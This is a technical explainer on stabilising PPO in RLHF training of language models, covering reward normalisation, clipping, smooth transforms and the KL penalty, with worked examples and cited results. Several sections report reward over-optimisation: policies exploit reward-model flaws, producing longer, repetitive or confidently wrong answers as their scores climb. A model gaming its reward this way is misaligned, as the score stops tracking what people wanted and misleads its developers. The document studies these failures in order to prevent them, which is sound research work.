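# Stabilising PPO in RLHF: reward whitening, reward clipping and control of the KL penalty

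## How PPO trains a language model and where it becomes unstable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it where a good answer is easier to recognise than to define, such as a helpful reply or a readable summary. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) sets out three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect people's preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. RLHF is now one part of a longer post-training sequence that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

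Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a common choice for the optimisation step. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used it to train a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. Training language models with PPO often fails, so practitioners stabilise it with small adjustments that rescale the reward, clip its extreme values or penalise the model for diverging from the reference model. They have shared many of these adjustments through code and blog posts.

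### The four models

The *policy*, $\pi_\theta$, is the language model being trained, with adjustable weights $\theta$. Given a prompt and the response so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the initial policy, usually taken after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The *reward model* takes a prompt $x$ and a complete response $y$ and returns a single number, the score $r(x,y)$. The *critic*, or value model, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) initialised the policy and the reference model from the same fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, and the critic from the reward model.

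The reward model learns from pairs of responses by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $r(x,y)$ is the score it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_w$ is the response people preferred, $y_l is the other one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to every score would not change it, so the comparisons do not determine the zero point of the scores.

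### One training step

Each step starts with a batch of prompts (1,024 in the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues). The policy samples a response to each prompt, and the code stores the probability of each sampled token. The reward model scores each finished response. OpenAI's code for that work, which Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reproduces and documents, assigns the score only to the last token.

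Next comes the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the reference model. At each token the code takes the log-probability under the policy, subtracts the log-probability under the reference model, and multiplies the difference by a coefficient $\beta$. What PPO receives at token $t$, the token reward, is therefore

$$R_t = -\beta\,[\log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)] + (\text{the score } r(x,y), \text{ if } t \text{ is the last token}).$$

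Here $y_t$ is the token, $s_t$ is the prompt plus all tokens before it, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy as it stood when it generated the response. Hugging Face works through a three-token response whose log-probability differences are −0.33, −0.04 and 0.64 and whose score is 0.4. With $\beta = 0.15$, the starting value in OpenAI's style runs, the token rewards come to about 0.05, 0.006 and 0.305. The two tokens that the policy made less likely than the reference model earn a little credit, and the one it made more likely pays. (The post prints the charge without its minus sign, which anyone copying the example should restore.)

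PPO uses the critic's predictions to turn these token rewards into advantages, which estimate how much better each token turned out than expected. Gradient steps then raise the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lower the probability of the rest, while the critic is trained to minimise the squared error between its predictions and the rewards that followed. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch before replacing it with new samples. Their runs used two million responses, so the cycle repeated about 1,950 times in the style tasks.

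### The objective and its optimum

Summed over a response, the token rewards give the score minus $\beta$ times the log of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Averaged over many sampled responses, that log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The run as a whole therefore tries to maximise

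$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi}[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $D$ is the set of training prompts and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses. Ziegler and colleagues gave the penalty several jobs. It keeps the policy's output varied, it holds the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores mean something, and in their style tasks it stood in for coherence, which the human raters were not judging.

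This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

with $Z(x)$ the number that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ sum to one. To see why, substitute $r(x,y) = \beta \log[\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)] + \beta \log Z(x)$ into the objective. For each prompt it becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The policy has no influence on the first term, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

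So the ideal policy is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and one scores a point higher, that response becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other when $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 times as likely when $\beta = 0.1$. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the policy, because the constant cancels in $Z(x)$. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten, so a KL coefficient is only meaningful relative to the scale of the scores.

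In practice, PPO approaches this optimum slowly. Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimum in a test where a known classifier supplied the reward. PPO was still well short of it after two million samples, though longer training closed most of the gap.

### Advantages and the clipped objective

One score at the end of a response says little about which tokens earned it. The usual way of spreading the credit is generalised advantage estimation, from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015). It begins with the critic's surprise at each token,

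$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction before token $t$, $V(s_{t+1})$ its prediction afterwards (zero once the response has ended), and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards. Ziegler and colleagues set $\gamma = 1$, so that reward at the end counts in full at the beginning. The advantage is a weighted sum of the surprises from token $t$ onward:

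$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much weight the sum gives to later terms. At $\lambda = 0$ the advantage is just $\delta_t$, which has little noise but is directly affected by any error in the critic. At $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$ the critic's intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the total reward received from step $t$ onward minus $V(s_t)$. This estimate is unbiased but noisy, because it depends on every random choice later in the response.

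In the three-token example, suppose the critic had predicted 0.30, 0.32 and 0.35. The surprises are then about 0.07, 0.04 and −0.05, and with $\lambda = 0.95$ the advantages are about 0.06, −0.01 and −0.05. Although the score was positive, the update slightly discourages the last token because the critic had predicted a higher reward. The final surprise also has less effect on the first token in longer responses. At $\lambda = 0.95$, its weight there is 0.31 in a 24-token response but practically zero in a 500-token response, where the early tokens depend on the critic's predictions for information about the final score.

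The advantages describe the policy that generated the batch, and the policy starts to change with the first gradient step. PPO tracks the change through the probability ratio

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)},$$

which equals 1 at the start of the update. It then maximises the clipped objective

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\big].$$

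The function $\mathrm{clip}$ keeps $\rho_t$ between the two given limits, and $\mathbb{E}_t$ averages over the tokens in the batch. The parameter $\epsilon$ sets the width of the permitted range and was 0.2 in the original proposal.

The minimum makes the clipping one-sided. For a token with advantage +0.5 whose ratio has reached 1.3, the unclipped term is 0.65 and the clipped term is 0.60. The objective takes 0.60, and because that value no longer changes with the ratio, the token stops contributing to the gradient. If the advantage is −0.5 instead, the terms are −0.65 and −0.60, the objective takes −0.65, and the gradient keeps pushing the ratio back down. Clipping thus ignores a change in the ratio only where the change would improve the objective. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the mechanism as removing the incentive to leave the band. This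 does not prevent ratios from leaving the band, and measured ratios do leave it.

### Two anchors

Ratio clipping and the KL penalty both keep the policy close to another model. Ratio clipping uses the version of the policy that sampled the current batch, while the KL penalty uses a fixed reference model. Only the KL penalty therefore measures change that accumulates across batches. For example, if a token's probability rose by the permitted 20 per cent in each of ten successive batches, every update would stay within the clipping limit, but the token would end up about six times as likely as it began.

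Published descriptions make the two KL penalties easy to confuse. Schulman and colleagues proposed a second version of PPO with a KL penalty and an adjustable coefficient $\beta$, but that penalty measures divergence from the old policy and serves the same purpose as clipping. Ziegler and colleagues used $\beta$ for the penalty on divergence from the reference model. Hugging Face, describing the controller that adjusts this second coefficient in OpenAI's code, mistakenly refers to divergence from the "previous policy" instead of the reference model.

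### Three ways a run fails

*Drift in the scale of rewards* means that the typical size or spread of the rewards changes while settings chosen for the old scale stay the same. One cause is that the policy's responses score differently as it improves, which *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) describes for reinforcement learning in general. Another is that the reward model can change during training. In some runs, Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times, each time with a new random output layer, and rescaled its scores to mean 0 and variance 1 to keep them comparable. Without such a correction, the critic has to fit values whose scale keeps changing, and a fixed $\beta$ gives a KL penalty that becomes weaker or stronger relative to the reward.

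*Explosion of the probability ratio* happens within a single update. Repeated gradient steps on one batch keep moving the probabilities of the same tokens in the same direction, until the policy no longer resembles the one that generated the responses used to estimate the advantages. Schulman and colleagues tested the effect of clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$. Without clipping or any penalty, it averaged −0.39, because on one task training left the agent far worse than random.

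*Over-optimisation* occurs when the reward model's score rises while the quality seen by people or independent judges falls. The training curves may still look healthy. In plain PPO runs by Zheng and colleagues, the training loss converged and the scores climbed, but neither human raters nor GPT-4 found the responses better. The policy had settled into longer, more uniform answers that the reward model favoured. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model for positive sentiment with no KL penalty, it continued a love story with strings such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily".

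The table shows where each technique is used in the training step. In its simplest form, whitening divides a batch of numbers by their standard deviation.

| Device | Where it acts | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Score normalisation | On the scores, before the KL charge | Drift in reward scale |
| Reward clipping | On the scores, usually after normalisation | Drift in reward scale, through extreme scores |
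| KL penalty | When scores become token rewards | Over-optimisation |
| Reward whitening | On the token rewards, before the advantages | Drift in reward scale |
| Advantage whitening | On the advantages, before the gradient steps | Drift in reward scale, as it reaches the policy update |
| Ratio clipping | In every gradient step | Explosion of the ratio |
| KL annealing or adaptive controller | On $\beta$, between batches | Over-optimisation |

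### Where the devices came from

Reward clipping is older than PPO. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) trained one network design on seven games with very different score scales. It replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, so that all the games could use the same learning rate. Across Atari as a whole, high scores range from 10 in one game to 89 million in another, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023). The 2013 paper acknowledged that clipping prevents the agent from telling a large reward from a small one. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* points out that an agent trained this way learns to collect rewards often, regardless of their total.

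PPO had accumulated many such additions by the time OpenAI released its standard code. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) counted nine that the PPO paper mentioned barely or not at all. These included dividing rewards by a running standard deviation, clipping rewards (usually to between −5 and 5 or −10 and 10), clipping the critic's updates, using special initial weights and lowering the learning rate during training. PPO's predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), limits the KL divergence between successive policies directly, which takes more computation. To find out how much of PPO's advantage over TRPO came from the additions, the researchers trained both algorithms with and without them on three simulated walking and hopping tasks, using at least 80 agents for each estimate. They also tested a version of PPO without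 ratio clipping.

| Algorithm | Code details | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO | no | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO | yes | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| TRPO | no | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| PPO without ratio clipping | yes | 2867 | 2371 | 831 |

On Hopper, the details raised PPO's average reward by 17 per cent and TRPO's by 21 per cent. The usual comparison is between PPO with the details and TRPO without them, and PPO leads on all three tasks. When neither algorithm has the details, PPO's lead disappears on Walker2d and shrinks by about four fifths on Hopper and by more than half on Humanoid. When both have them, TRPO beats PPO on Humanoid.

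The evidence on ratio clipping is more mixed than Engstrom and colleagues' conclusion that it is unnecessary for high performance. PPO without clipping matched the full version on Humanoid and came close on Hopper, but it trailed by more than 400 points on Walker2d, even with the benefit of a search over which details to use. Computing limits also restricted the full one-by-one comparison to four of the nine details. Reward scaling, initial weights and the falling learning rate each made a significant difference in that comparison. Reward clipping was not among the four, so the study gives no separate estimate of its effect.

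Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) ran a broader study, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, varying more than 50 design choices across over 250,000 agents on five simulated control tasks. Some of the biggest effects came from choices that few papers discuss. Shrinking the initial weights of the policy's last layer improved results on Humanoid by 66 per cent. Normalising the critic's targets was crucial on two tasks and clearly harmful on another. Normalising advantages within each minibatch hardly mattered, and clipping the critic's updates hurt performance at every threshold they tried.

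They also found that KL penalties and similar constraints seldom helped, and suggested that PPO's ratio clipping had already made them redundant. That finding does not apply to the KL penalty in RLHF, which penalises divergence from the reference model mainly to keep the policy from exploiting a flawed reward model. Those tests did not have this problem because the simulator's reward was the real goal.

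PPO's implementation details were already in use for language models when the two 2020 studies of them appeared. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues published work that used OpenAI's PPO code with most of its default values and added a KL penalty. Hugging Face found that the release included whitened rewards and advantages, an adaptive KL coefficient, and the clipped critic updates from the robotics code. In 2020, the largest study of PPO's details advised against clipping the critic's loss, but Zheng and colleagues still clipped it in the recipe they recommended in 2023. The advice may not hold for language models, since both 2020 studies trained small networks to control simulated bodies.

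## Scaling and clipping the reward model's scores

A reward model's score means little by itself. A response that scores 3 may be excellent under one reward model and below average under another, even if both learned from the same comparisons. But PPO trades off this score against the KL penalty, so many practitioners rescale the scores first, and some also clip extreme values.

### Why a score has no natural zero

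The reward model learns only from differences between scores, so their zero point is arbitrary. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out that it can differ from prompt to prompt. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so adding a prompt-specific constant $C(x)$ to their scores leaves the loss unchanged. The comparisons therefore don't show whether a response scoring 2 on a cooking question is better than one scoring 1 on a legal question.

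For a later study of summarisation, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Hugging Face trained each size of reward model four times with different random seeds. At 2.8 billion parameters, the mean score on the validation set averaged 0.9 across the four seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.4. The spread of scores around the mean varied much less, averaging 1.36 with a standard deviation of 0.21.

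Differences between scores have a unit in principle. In the loss, the logistic function of the difference is the probability that people prefer the first response, so a gap of one point should mean a 73 per cent preference and a gap of two points 88 per cent. Hugging Face found that its reward models were more accurate on pairs with larger gaps, but their accuracy did not match the predicted percentages. A one-point gap may therefore indicate a stronger preference with one reward model than with another.

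Adding a constant to the reward model's scores leaves the ideal policy unchanged, even if the constant differs by prompt, but it matters when the code combines scores with fixed numbers. Ziegler and colleagues gave a score of −1 to any continuation without a full stop in the required place, which is a penalty if ordinary responses average 0. But in two examples printed by Hugging Face, the supervised model's summaries scored −3.4 and −4.0, and on that scale a score of −1 would reward a response for breaking the rule. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, left their scores unnormalised and gave truncated responses a much lower fixed score, such as −10.

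### Ways to set the scale

Ziegler and colleagues set the scale once, from samples of the original language model. Hugging Face describes the procedure in OpenAI's code. The model generates responses to prompts from the target dataset, the reward model scores them, and the code records their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. (The usual symbol for a standard deviation is $\sigma$, which here already stands for the logistic function.) It then replaces every raw score $r$ with $g\,r + b$, where the gain and bias are

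$$g = \frac{1}{s}, \qquad b = -\frac{\mu}{s}.$$

If the samples average 2 with a standard deviation of 1.6, the gain is 0.625 and the bias is −1.25. A raw score of 4 then becomes 1.25, which is 1.25 standard deviations above the original model's average. The code sets the gain and bias both before and after it trains the reward model. Since the samples come from a frozen model, a normalised score means the same thing as long as the reward model doesn't change.

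Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) shifted the scores, without rescaling them, so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. A positive score then means that the reward model rates a summary above the average for the human-written ones. Hugging Face copied this by scoring the whole fine-tuning dataset and building the average into the reward model's last layer as an offset.

For Llama 2 (2023), Meta's developers converted the reward models' outputs from probabilities back to unbounded scores. They then whitened these scores before subtracting the KL penalty, partly to keep the scores and the penalty in balance.

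A third approach uses running statistics, the mean and standard deviation of all scores so far in the run. These follow the policy as it improves, but with a delay. Statistics from the current batch alone have no delay, but they make a response's normalised score depend on the other responses in the batch. For example, if four responses score 0, 1, 2 and 3, the one that scored 2 gets 0.45 after normalisation. If the best response had scored 9 instead of 3, the same response would get −0.28, and the update would tend to discourage it. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the same side effect in a related method that normalises rewards within a group of responses. Changing one reward can change the advantages of responses whose own rewards stayed the same.

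Normalising scores with each batch's own statistics also makes every batch average zero, so a developer has to log the raw scores to see whether the reward is rising.

### The scale of the scores sets the strength of the KL penalty

The ideal policy depends on the size of the scores relative to $\beta$, so normalising the scores changes the strength of the KL penalty. Taking the factor $1/s$ out of the objective shows by how much:

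$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{r-\mu}{s}\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} \;=\; \frac{1}{s}\Big(\mathbb{E}[r] - \mu - \beta s\,\mathrm{KL}\Big).$$

The expression in brackets is the original objective with a KL coefficient of $\beta s$, apart from the constant $\mu$, which does not affect which policy is best. Dividing the scores by $s$ is therefore equivalent to multiplying $\beta$ by $s$.

On the validation set, the scores from Hugging Face's reward models had average standard deviations of 1.66, 1.36 and 1.91 at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. A KL coefficient of 0.05 on normalised scores would therefore equal 0.083, 0.068 and 0.096 on the raw scores. Hugging Face used 0.05 at all three sizes, on scores that it had shifted but not rescaled. This is equivalent to about 0.030, 0.037 and 0.026 on normalised scores, so the penalty was about 40 per cent stronger for the middle model than for the largest.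 These figures are approximate, because the validation summaries came from many different models and a single policy's responses may vary less.

Whitening the token rewards after the KL charge doesn't change the balance between score and penalty, since it divides both by the same number.

Doubling both the reward model's scores and the KL coefficient $\beta$ leaves the ideal policy unchanged, but it can still affect training. The critic minimises a squared error, so its loss can quadruple, and a learning rate that suited the old scale may then be too high.

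### When the scale moves during training

If the code keeps re-estimating $s$, the strength of the KL penalty changes even though $\beta$ does not. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.05 and the scores start with a standard deviation of 1.9, so the coefficient is 0.095 on the raw scale. Later the policy settles on a narrow range of good answers, and the standard deviation falls to 0.6. The logs still show 0.05, but the coefficient on the raw scale is now 0.03. A one-point gain in raw score therefore offsets the penalty on about three times as much divergence from the reference model as it did at the start.

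Running normalisation can also strengthen the KL penalty relative to the reward if the standard deviation of the scores rises. Zheng and colleagues found that the distribution of scores hardly changed while training was stable and developed a long tail after the policy had collapsed into a few patterns. A long tail raises the standard deviation, so the penalty would strengthen, but only after the collapse had begun. Normalisation would also shrink the score differences between ordinary responses.

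Computing the gain and bias from fixed reference samples avoids both effects. With running statistics, a developer can log $\beta s$ alongside $\beta$ to show the penalty's strength in raw reward points.

### Clipping the scores

Reward clipping sets a limit $\delta$ and moves any score beyond it to the limit. Combined with normalisation, the formula is

$$\tilde r(x,y) = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\mu}{s},\; -\delta,\; \delta\right).$$

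The effect of clipping depends heavily on the limit. If normalised scores followed a bell curve, a limit of 5, common in PPO code for simulated control, would clip fewer than one in a million. A limit of 1 would clip about a third of the scores. At 0.3, the strictest value discussed below, about three quarters would be set to either -0.3 or 0.3, and the policy would learn little more than whether each response was above or below average.

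If three responses have normalised scores of 0.5, 1.5 and 4.0, clipping at 1 changes them to 0.5, 1 and 1. The second and third now tie, and only the KL penalty separates them. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.05 and the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model, summed over the response, is 6 for the second response and 14 for the third. The penalties are then 0.3 and 0.7, so the total rewards are 0.7 and 0.3. PPO now favours the second response over the third, despite its lower score before clipping, because it is closer to the reference model.

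If a response scoring 4.0 really is much better, clipping its score deprives the policy of a useful signal. If the reward model has given a high score to something unlike its training data, clipping limits the incentive to produce more of it. Clipping is harder to defend at the lower end. Scores of −1.2 and −3 both become −1, so the policy gains nothing by improving a response from −3 to −1.2.

The order of clipping and subtracting the KL penalty also matters. The example clips the score first, so the penalty always counts in full. If the code subtracted the penalty first and clipped the total, the second and third responses would have totals of 1.2 and 3.3 and would tie at 1. The third response's penalty could then reach 3.0, equal to a log-ratio of 60, before its reward began to fall. Code that clips each token's reward separately has a milder version of this problem, because only the last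 token's penalty is combined with the score before clipping.

### Smooth limits

A smooth function can limit high scores without producing ties. Wang and colleagues derive one from the assumption that the aim is to produce responses that people would prefer to some reference response. Their transformed score is the logarithm of the probability of that preference,

$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big),$$

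where $r_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the score of the reference response. Well below the reference, $u$ rises almost point for point with the score. Above it, $u$ levels off towards zero.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leave out the logarithm and use the probability itself, $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, averaged over several reference responses. They call the method Preference as Reward (PAR). The result always lies between 0 and 1, so it flattens very low scores as well as very high ones. Applied to the three scores in the example, with a reference score of 1, the transformations give:

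| Transformation | Score 0.5 | Score 1.5 | Score 4.0 | Gap between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Clipping at 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Log-sigmoid | −0.97 | −0.47 | −0.05 | 0.43 |
| Sigmoid (PAR) | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.33 |

The case for flattening high scores is that a reward model is unlikely to distinguish an excellent response from a slightly better one. Wang and colleagues compare two responses with predicted win rates of 99 and 99.9 per cent against the reference. With a KL coefficient of 1, the ideal policy raises the second response's probability relative to the first tenfold under raw scores, but by only about 1 per cent under the log-sigmoid.

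Any such curve needs a meaningful zero, which raw scores lack. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the supervised model, trained predictors of the scores' mean and spread, and set the reference, the score treated as zero, at the estimated 85th percentile. For harmlessness, they took the reference from variations on "I can't answer that". Applying the log-sigmoid with a raw score of zero as the reference for every prompt gave worse results than using raw scores. Centring the scores without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, because subtracting a constant for each prompt leaves the ideal policy unchanged.

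They tested the full method with PPO on a small PaLM 2 model, using a 220-million-parameter reward model for each property. They trained policies with many KL coefficients and compared those with the same KL divergence from the starting model. Policies trained on transformed scores did better at every divergence, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2. They also relied less on formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional, two habits that the reward models favoured. Transformed scores required a smaller coefficient than raw ones to reach the same divergence. Comparing policies at equal divergence therefore separates the effect of the curve's shape from the strength of the penalty, so the results are good evidence for the shape, at least for small models.

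The transformation also affects how scores combine. Suppose one response has a 90 per cent chance of beating its reference on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another has 45 per cent on one and 99 per cent on the other. The two raw scores add up to the same total for each response. After the log-sigmoid, the balanced response has the higher total, and with a KL coefficient of 1 the ideal policy favours it by a factor of about 1.8.

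*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) describes a similar curve with adjustable parts, which is steeper below a threshold and flatter above it. An automatic judge preferred the resulting model to a baseline trained on untransformed rewards 75 per cent of the time on harmlessness, and rated it equal or better 52 per cent of the time on helpfulness. Removing the flattening above the threshold slightly reduced harmlessness and slightly increased helpfulness, so limiting the high scores contributed little of the benefit in that experiment.

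### Does the shape matter, or only the scale?

Fu and colleagues compared more methods than anyone else cited here. They used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, on about 33,000 prompts. They then had the model DeepSeek-V3 judge the trained model's responses against those of the supervised model that training started from. The table gives the results after one pass through the data. The win rates are from the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark and are corrected for length.

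| Treatment of the scores | Win rate against the starting model (%) | Response length (starting model = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Subtract running mean, divide by running standard deviation | 0.03 | 3.5 |
| Clip at one standard deviation from the running mean | 0.0 | 3.4 |
| Rescale by running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 1.3 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6 | 1.7 |
| Sigmoid (PAR) | 70.8 | 1.3 |

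Fu and colleagues conclude that a reward should have an upper bound, rise quickly at first and then level off. They argue that large rewards make the critic's targets too variable to learn, which leads to unreliable advantages and overly large policy updates.

The results don't establish that the shape of the curve is responsible, because every run used the same KL coefficient, 0.005. The methods in the second and fourth rows both subtract one number from the score and divide by another, so at any given moment each has the same ideal policy as raw scores with a larger $\beta$. Their curves have the same shape, yet one method reached a win rate of 67 per cent and the other almost zero. They differ in the divisor. In Hugging Face's 1-billion-parameter reward model, the gap between the highest and lowest validation scores was about eight times the standard deviation. If Fu and colleagues' scores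 had similar proportions, rescaling by the minimum and maximum made the KL penalty about eight times as strong as dividing by the standard deviation did.

Another of their experiments supports this. With raw scores, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's score but improved the win rate. Capping the raw score at a fixed value had a similar effect. The clipping method that failed in the table used limits that followed the running mean, so the limits rose with the scores.

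The critic-based explanation may still be partly right, since a larger divisor also gives the critic smaller targets. Fu and colleagues found that PAR helped less with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm without a critic, and take this as support. But GRPO also divides rewards by their spread within each group, which cancels any change of scale, so PAR should help less under either explanation. Their theorem on the variance of the critic's targets doesn't settle the matter, because its bound of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is a million at their discount of 0.999, and it assumes that every token reward, including the KL penalty, is smaller than 1 in magnitude.

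On a second dataset, PPO with raw scores collapsed on Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, while PPO with PAR remained stable on both. On Qwen3-4B, raw scores caused no collapse and PAR helped little. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR hardly improves the best checkpoint of a run. Its main advantage is that a run keeps producing good checkpoints for longer, which gives the developer more time to stop it.

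Another approach leaves the score unbounded and subtracts a further penalty. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, measure how much the total size of the activations shrinks across the model's last layer, and penalise the policy when this shrinkage differs from the supervised model's. On helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred their Llama 3 8B model to one trained with the ordinary KL penalty in 59 per cent of comparisons and judged it worse in 11 per cent. This penalty still has to be in proportion to the score, so, like $\beta$, it depends on the score's scale.

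### Scaling and clipping on a 7-billion-parameter model

Zheng and colleagues tested the older devices directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, with 128 responses sampled at a time, and stopped runs once the trend was clear. They compared plain PPO with three treatments:

- *Reward scaling* divides rewards by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum, without subtracting the mean or clipping.
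- *Reward normalisation with clipping* uses the formula given earlier. They tried several limits, including a strict one of 0.3.
- *Advantage normalisation with clipping* does the same to the advantages, within each minibatch.

Runs with reward scaling alone showed no visible difference from plain PPO. This contradicts Engstrom and colleagues, who found that scaling mattered in simulated control. One possible reason is that these runs seem to have had no KL penalty, which Zheng and colleagues introduce in a separate experiment. Without a penalty to weigh against the score, dividing the scores cannot change which policy is best.

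Normalisation with clipping steadied the runs, as did strict clipping of the advantages. All the clipping limits gave similar results early on, but looser limits later let the policy change more and reach higher scores. Even the limit of 0.3 seems only to have delayed a collapse, since the scores, KL divergence and perplexity (a measure of the policy's uncertainty about its next token) were still drifting upward, and Zheng and colleagues expected the same collapse with longer training. Only a KL penalty or a penalty on the policy's entropy, the randomness of its choices, kept training stable for long.

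Looser limits led to higher scores but not better responses in human evaluation. Errors in the reward models help to explain why. Zheng and colleagues examined the test pairs on which the models' scores differed most from human preferences. The Chinese model had given higher scores to much longer answers, some with invented facts. The English model had scored confident but wrong answers above ones that honestly admitted to lacking information. A policy that exploits such errors gets worse as its score rises. This makes the clipping limit hard to tune, because the score cannot be used to choose the best limit. Zheng and colleagues recommend a loose limit together with other constraints on the policy.

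They also advise against combining several of these treatments. Clipping the advantages interfered with clipping the critic's updates. The only two combinations that converged were reward scaling with a clipped critic, and normalising and clipping only the rewards and advantages.

Their recommended recipe, PPO-max, consists of the following steps:

1. Start the critic from the reward model and train it before the policy begins to change.
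2. Normalise the scores with running statistics and clip them.
3. Subtract a KL penalty at each token.
4. Clip the critic's loss and limit the overall size of each gradient step.
5. Keep the store of sampled responses small, so that the policy trains on recent ones.
6. Add some ordinary language-model training on pretraining text, to preserve general abilities.

This recipe combines normalised and clipped rewards with a clipped critic. It ran stably for 10,000 steps, although it was not one of the two combinations that had converged in the separate test. Human raters preferred the resulting English model to its supervised starting point by 62 per cent to 5 on harmlessness and by 44 per cent to 30 on helpfulness. The whole recipe therefore improved on supervised training, but these comparisons don't isolate the effect of how the scores were treated. Zheng and colleagues say that they were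 aiming for stability more than for the best final model.

### Training without normalisation

Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model with PPO without normalising the scores or whitening the token rewards. They report that their reward models had very different output ranges and that PPO worked well despite this variation, though they show no experiment that isolates its effect. Three of the four other codebases they surveyed normalised the scores.

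Several features of Ivison and colleagues' setup may have kept training stable without normalisation. They whitened the advantages, which removes most of the effect of the reward's scale on the policy update. They made only one pass over each batch, having found that several passes destabilised training. They also always used a KL penalty, whereas Zheng and colleagues' failures came from plain PPO, apparently without one. The two findings are therefore compatible, since normalisation may be unnecessary when other measures already keep training stable.

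PPO's tolerance for different score ranges must have limits, however. Ivison and colleagues tried KL coefficients $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.05 and found that, with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, overall performance dropped sharply as $\beta$ fell. Cutting $\beta$ to a fifth has the same effect on the ideal policy as multiplying the scores by five, so a run that is sensitive to $\beta$ should also be sensitive to the scale of the scores, unless the developer adjusts $\beta$ to compensate.

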